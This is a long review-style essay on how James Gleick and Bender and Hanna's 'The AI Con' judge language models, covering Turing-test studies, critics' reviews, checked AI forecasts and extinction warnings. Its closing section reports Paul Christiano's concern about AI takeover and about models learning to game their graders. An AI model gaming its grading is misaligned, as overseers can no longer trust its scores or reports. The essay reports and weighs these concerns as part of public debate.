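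Some of the models got only a basic instruction that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others got a persona, a detailed description of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also reports a replication with 205 new participants, fifteen-minute chats and a newer model, GPT-5. The figures show how often judges picked the machine as the human:

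| System | Instruction | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 38% | – |
| GPT-4o | basic | 21% | – |
| ELIZA (1960s) | none | 23% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing had predicted, and judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona, it lost most of its games. Bergen's explanation was that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how, so they needed instructions from a person.

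A later test in Finland weakens that objection. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions, adding only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The games were in Finnish, had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided.

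With so few games, the judges' true accuracy could still be nearly two in three. The more useful finding is that most of them looked for slang, missing commas and other signs of casual speech, and were wrong more often than right when they relied on those clues. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or probed for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

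"Done" is therefore fair for text chats of up to about an hour with ordinary judges. It may not hold for experts, or for people who share a way of life and know what to ask. The San Diego students did slightly better than the online panel, possibly because they could ask each other about campus.

### What a successful imitation proves

Gleick reports that Turing believed a machine deserved some credit for thinking if nobody could tell it apart from a person. Gleick says we can no longer tell, but he concludes only that "we can be fooled". He needs a reason not to draw Turing's conclusion, and the only one he has given by that point is his claim that chatbots just predict words.

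The experiments provide a better reason. Judges picked people as human because they made typing mistakes or didn't know things, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that these weren't the kinds of intelligence he thought Turing had in mind. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If it measured minds, the people who lost to GPT-4.5, as happened in 73 percent of games, would have less of a mind than the model.

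This shows only that passing doesn't prove a machine has a mind, although Gleick's talk of counterfeits and imposters makes it sound as if the machine has none. The man in Turing's original game is an imposter too. If he wins, he has fooled the judge into believing he is a woman, but he was thinking the whole time. Boyle, whom Lee quotes, limits the claim appropriately when he writes that "sentences do not imply sentience".

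A model trained to imitate what people write will produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. This makes the descriptions much weaker evidence, and they can't settle whether the model has feelings.

### Dawkins, Claude and ELIZA

Gleick had been writing about software that resembles people since at least 2015, when he wrote an essay on Twitter bots for the New York Review of Books. He returned to the subject in 2026 with *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of *Artificial Intimacy* by the MIT psychologist Sherry Turkle and *Inventing ELIZA*, a history of the first chatbot by eight authors. His site gives no date for the review, but the review discusses articles from May 2026 and was online by 23 November. Turkle's publisher set her book's release for 29 September, so the review most likely appeared in the autumn, though reviewers had copies earlier.

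The essay opens with the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who "appears to have gone a bit mad". Dawkins spent two days talking to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and concluded that it was conscious. He renamed it Claudia, gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and was so moved by its response that he told it "you bloody well are" conscious. He wrote that he kept any doubts to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

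Gleick diagnoses the ELIZA effect, our tendency to see a mind in a program that talks. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist by looking for keywords and turning the user's words into questions. If someone typed that they were depressed, it asked whether they had come because they were depressed. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how the program worked and still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

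Dawkins's feeling of friendship is poor evidence, since people felt the same about ELIZA, a program that did almost nothing. But the comparison doesn't show what goes on inside Claude, which works very differently from a list of keywords. Judges who had fifteen minutes with ELIZA were rarely fooled.

The biggest change since the 1960s is in the business. Gleick lists companies such as Replika and Character.AI that charge monthly fees for artificial friends and lovers, one of them under the slogan "Meet AIs that feel alive". The essay also displays Turkle's line "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception", which sounds like Gleick's own 2025 complaint. Cooperman (2026) makes the attribution to Turkle clear in *Artificial Intimacy*.

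The exchange with Dawkins fits that line badly. In 2022 LaMDA told a Google researcher that it had consciousness and feelings. When Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. Gleick mocks the word "honestly" in that reply, but Claude claimed much less than LaMDA had, and Dawkins dismissed its uncertainty.

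## How were the essay and the book received, and what have later events shown?

Hardly anyone seems to have argued with Gleick's 2025 essay in print, though he was still making the case against chatbots in 2026. *The AI Con* got many more reviews, and some of the harsher reviewers raised problems that also apply to Gleick's essay.

### The essay's few traces

We found no letters to the Review about the essay and no published replies to it. We can't tell from this whether readers agreed with it.

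Willard McCarty recommended the essay to the Humanist list on 3 July 2025, the day after hearing Britain's health secretary, Wes Streeting, promise on the radio that AI would help rebuild the National Health Service. McCarty was appalled that such talk met so little resistance. He asked whether digital humanists, who use computers to study literature and history, had a moral duty to explain the technology they champion, and he offered Gleick's science writing as a model. He invited comments, but the message index of Humanist (2025) lists no further messages under his subject line up to early January 2026. A long debate on the list called "repetition vs intelligence" had begun on 8 May, eight weeks before the essay came out, so it wasn't a response to Gleick.

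Northwood School has posted the full text on its website, presumably for students to read.

The *Reviews* page of The AI Con's website also quotes the essay as praise, crediting the Review but not Gleick. It joins the essay's subtitle, about an industry that depends on plagiarism and exploited labour, to a passage that begins "This is what Bender and Hanna mean by hype". In the essay, "this" refers to Sam Altman's promises for GPT-5, but on the website it seems to refer to the plagiarism. None of the quoted sentences evaluates the book, and the website omits one that does, in which Gleick credits Bender and Hanna with exposing "the wizard behind the curtain".

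### Reviews of the book

Most of the early reviews were friendly. Kirkus Reviews called the book "refreshingly contrarian", and Publishers Weekly called it a "scathing takedown". Steven Poole, reviewing it in *The Guardian* on 19 May 2025, enjoyed the sarcasm and found Bender and Hanna persuasive on the harm of relying on AI. *New Scientist*'s reviewer thought many of their arguments about harm to society were correct, whether or not the systems were more powerful than the book suggests. This sets aside the book's argument about what the systems can do, but it's sensible, because the evidence about bail algorithms or underpaid data workers doesn't depend on whether chatbots understand anything.

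Raju (2025), in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, shows why the two halves can't always be separated. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, shares much of Bender and Hanna's distrust of the industry, but he argues that they underestimate what AI will do to workers because they dismiss its power. Bender and Hanna say AI won't replace your job but will make it much worse. Raju expects it to make some programmers' skills redundant, and he compares these programmers to the textile mill workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, who were relatively privileged until the mills closed about 40 years ago. The workers' sudden poverty fed sectarian politics. This is the most useful criticism of the book, because it shows how doubt about a machine's abilities can lead to complacency about its effects.

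Raju also complains that the book describes how some researchers misuse AI but doesn't mention that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to work on protein folding. Biologists had struggled for decades to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, until researchers made major advances with an AI model. Bender doesn't seem to have answered him directly, but in her January 2026 encyclopedia article she lists protein-structure prediction among the "diverse and unrelated technologies" that people call AI, and she treats grouping it with chatbots as part of the marketing pitch. She is right that a good protein model is no evidence that ChatGPT gives good medical advice. But "unrelated" is too strong because, as Raju points out, the protein work drew on algorithms that others had developed for processing language.

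Raju's argument against the parrot label is less convincing. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can form $10^{30}$ different sequences of six tokens, far more than the number of sentences ever written. Raju concludes that a model which responds sensibly to long inputs can't just be repeating memorised text. That rules out recitation, but Bender claimed that models stitch words together by probability, and Shannon's procedure with random pages also produced sentences that nobody had written before. The Othello experiments Raju cites are stronger evidence against the label.

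Jerry Lawson, a lawyer, is much less sympathetic in his *Book Review* (2025) for LLRX, a web journal on legal research and technology. He calls the book "a polemic disguised as analysis" and prefers *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which came out about seven months earlier and acknowledges that generative AI is already useful. He objects that Bender and Hanna lump older systems, such as credit scoring, together with chatbots. He also describes their interview with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French and told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short trip to Paris. They advised him to look at French newspapers and ask people in the street.

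Lawson's most specific charge is about how Bender and Hanna handle evidence. They quote a Wharton professor who thinks AI could do a great deal for equality in education, and reply that "a long history of ed tech" shows otherwise. According to Lawson, they don't name the professor, Ethan Mollick, or mention his book *Co-Intelligence*, which describes using AI in his own classes. The history of disappointing classroom technology is a good reason for doubt, but they should still have addressed what Mollick reports, especially since their book criticizes others for careless citation.

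The angriest review, *"The AI Con" Con* by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes fair objections. The blogger thinks that Bender and Hanna describe the AI of 2020, and notes that they admit to not using the products they criticise. They call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete", which leaves out the abilities that models gain in post-training. They describe chatbots giving bad health advice but don't compare this with the benefit of getting good advice in seconds. They also take a failed attempt to use language models in research as a sign that the models won't help science, which is like concluding from early crashes that nobody would ever fly.

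Other parts of the review are careless. The blogger thinks it is inconsistent to say that AI is useless and that it replaces writers, but both can be true if studios will accept a worse script because it's cheaper, as the striking screenwriters feared. The blogger also says that the slogan "AI is always people" is based on human oversight of some self-driving cars, but the book describes data labellers, content moderators and the people whose work went into the training data as well.

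Bender has shown little interest in compromising with such critics. When the journalist Robert Wright asked how she could know that AIs aren't conscious, she replied that she only talks with people who take her own humanity as an axiom. She may well be tired of the comparison, but this doesn't answer Wright's question. She gives a better reply to the charge of imbalance in a newsletter article with Decca Muldowney, *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), which calls it "untenable" to recognise the harms of these systems while making room for responsible use. Bender and Muldowney accept that people turn to chatbots because of real needs, such as health advice they can't otherwise get, but argue that a real need doesn't make the product effective or justify its harms. That's true, but a list of harms doesn't show that they outweigh the benefits.

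### The forecasts Gleick quotes as hype

Gleick sets the predictions of Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei beside one that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to *Life* magazine in 1970. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Gleick finds that today's predictions "have the same flavor". Minsky was badly wrong, so the comparison is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but some of the later forecasts have already fared better:

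| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | around the end of 2025 | missed |
| Altman: GPT-5 smarter than he is | February 2025 | GPT-5's release | missed, if he meant AGI |
| Altman: ten years of science in one | February 2025 | no clear date | met in mathematics, open elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI proves unsolved theorems | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | met |
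| Amodei: AI writes difficult codebases from scratch | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | largely met |
| Amodei: AI writes extremely good novels | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | open |
| Amodei: AI smarter than a Nobel winner in most fields | October 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | open |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2025 | one to five years | open |

In an interview on X, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". By the end of 2025, models could beat most people at many tests but still failed at plenty of work that ordinary professionals do, so his forecast was wrong on any natural reading.

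At a panel in Berlin, Altman said he didn't expect to be smarter than GPT-5. Gleick reads this as a promise of AGI, which goes further than the words he quotes. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Altman said it still lacked something important for AGI, the ability to keep learning after release. His Berlin remark is too vague to judge on its own, since machines already outperformed people at some tasks, such as long division.

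Gleick also paraphrases Amodei, the head of Anthropic, loosely when he says that Amodei "expects" an AI smarter than Nobel winners as early as 2026. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the essay Gleick quotes, Amodei wrote that it *could* come that early but could also take much longer. Such a forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong, which is a good reason to be wary of it. But in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and cited Amodei's essay. "Expects" therefore misstates the passage, though it roughly matches the company's position. Amodei also said "could" when he made his prediction about jobs to the news site Axios. His hopes for curing cancer and doubling the human lifespan concerned the five to ten years after such an AI arrives, so nobody can judge them yet.

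The forecast about theorems has come true. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described two of the results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. No one knows a fast general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction.

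There were many other successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. Fewer were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, and the record for a single year was four. By this measure mathematics has gone well past Altman's ten years of progress in one, though it took later models than GPT-5. The measure favours famous problems, and solving a problem isn't the same as understanding a subject. But the figures also count against the suspicion that AI mostly succeeds by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

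In software, the best example is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, described how Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Gleick had explained such abilities by saying that models have code libraries "ready to be copied and rearranged", but there was no Rust version of Bun to copy. But the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, so this wasn't quite writing a codebase from scratch, which also means deciding what to build.

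Gleick writes that no chatbot could have come up with "April is the cruelest month". *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people without expertise in poetry tried to tell poems by well-known poets, including T. S. Eliot, from ChatGPT's imitations. They did slightly worse than chance and rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to follow, so the ratings may reflect readers' patience more than the poems' quality. Novels are harder to judge, because they have to hold together for hundreds of pages and it can be unclear who wrote them. Language models wrote most of the text of Stephen Marche's 2023 mystery *Death of an Author*, but Marche planned the story and chose what to keep.

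The broadest forecast, that AI would outdo Nobel winners in most fields, looks doubtful for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks came from one organisation, and its staff decided what counted as good, but the models also struggled to pick out the key finding in a set of results, a skill one would expect of a Nobel winner.

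### Are extinction warnings hype?

Gleick's examples of credulous journalism include the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Tech Leaders Warn". The story reported a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that urged the world to take the risk as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did many university researchers and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Gleick says such headlines repeat "industry claims", but that is only partly true here, because many of the signers were from outside the industry.

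Bender and Hanna's British publisher describes fears about AI as "symptoms of the hype" that companies use to justify taking data and replacing meaningful work. People still make this charge. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran 2026), a podcast from November, the journalist Gil Duran asks whether the story of a superintelligence that saves or destroys humanity is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power.

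The book's sixth chapter has more specific arguments, several of which the blogger quotes in *"The AI Con" Con*. Bender and Hanna describe the doom scenario as one in which machines become "sentient" enough to have interests of their own. They see no solid evidence that AI research is heading towards such machines, and they think extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They reject alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, because they think it presupposes that AI development is inevitable. They also object that people worry about hypothetical rogue algorithms while ignoring those who are suffering now, mostly in poor countries.

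The first of these arguments is beside the point, because a system that carries out long plans can be dangerous without feeling anything, just as a chess program can beat you without wanting to win. The objection to alignment is also weak because, as the blogger points out, we can prepare for biological weapons without thinking that anyone is certain to build them.

The blogger responds to the charge of indifference to present suffering by saying that effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. That answers the charge but not the complaint about public attention, because senators who spend an hour on p(doom) can't spend that hour on wrongful arrests.

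The demand for evidence is more serious, and Bender and Hanna are entitled to make it. But one reason they gave in 2024 for rejecting the warnings, that what companies are developing "does not work" for most people, has become much weaker. AI has since proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. It's no longer safe to assume that AI will stay too incompetent to be a threat, though the ability to prove theorems doesn't in itself make it dangerous.

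People without a product to launch have also given such warnings. In November 2026, the Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* reported on that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

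Bender and Hanna could reply that even a sincere warning helps the companies by making their products sound powerful. It may, though a company gains less from a warning that nobody can control its product. Lawson, who dislikes most of the book, thinks its mockery works best against people who say that AI could destroy humanity and also oppose any limits on it. Such people exist, and their opposition to limits is good evidence that they don't believe their own warnings, but it isn't evidence about whether Hinton and Christiano believe theirs.

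Christiano also gave a reason that doesn't involve sentience. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from helping people, and he worries that models are learning to game the grading. Two eminent researchers can be wrong about whether this leads to a takeover, which is a matter of judgment. But researchers can test whether models game their graders, and the answer won't depend on who profits from the warning.
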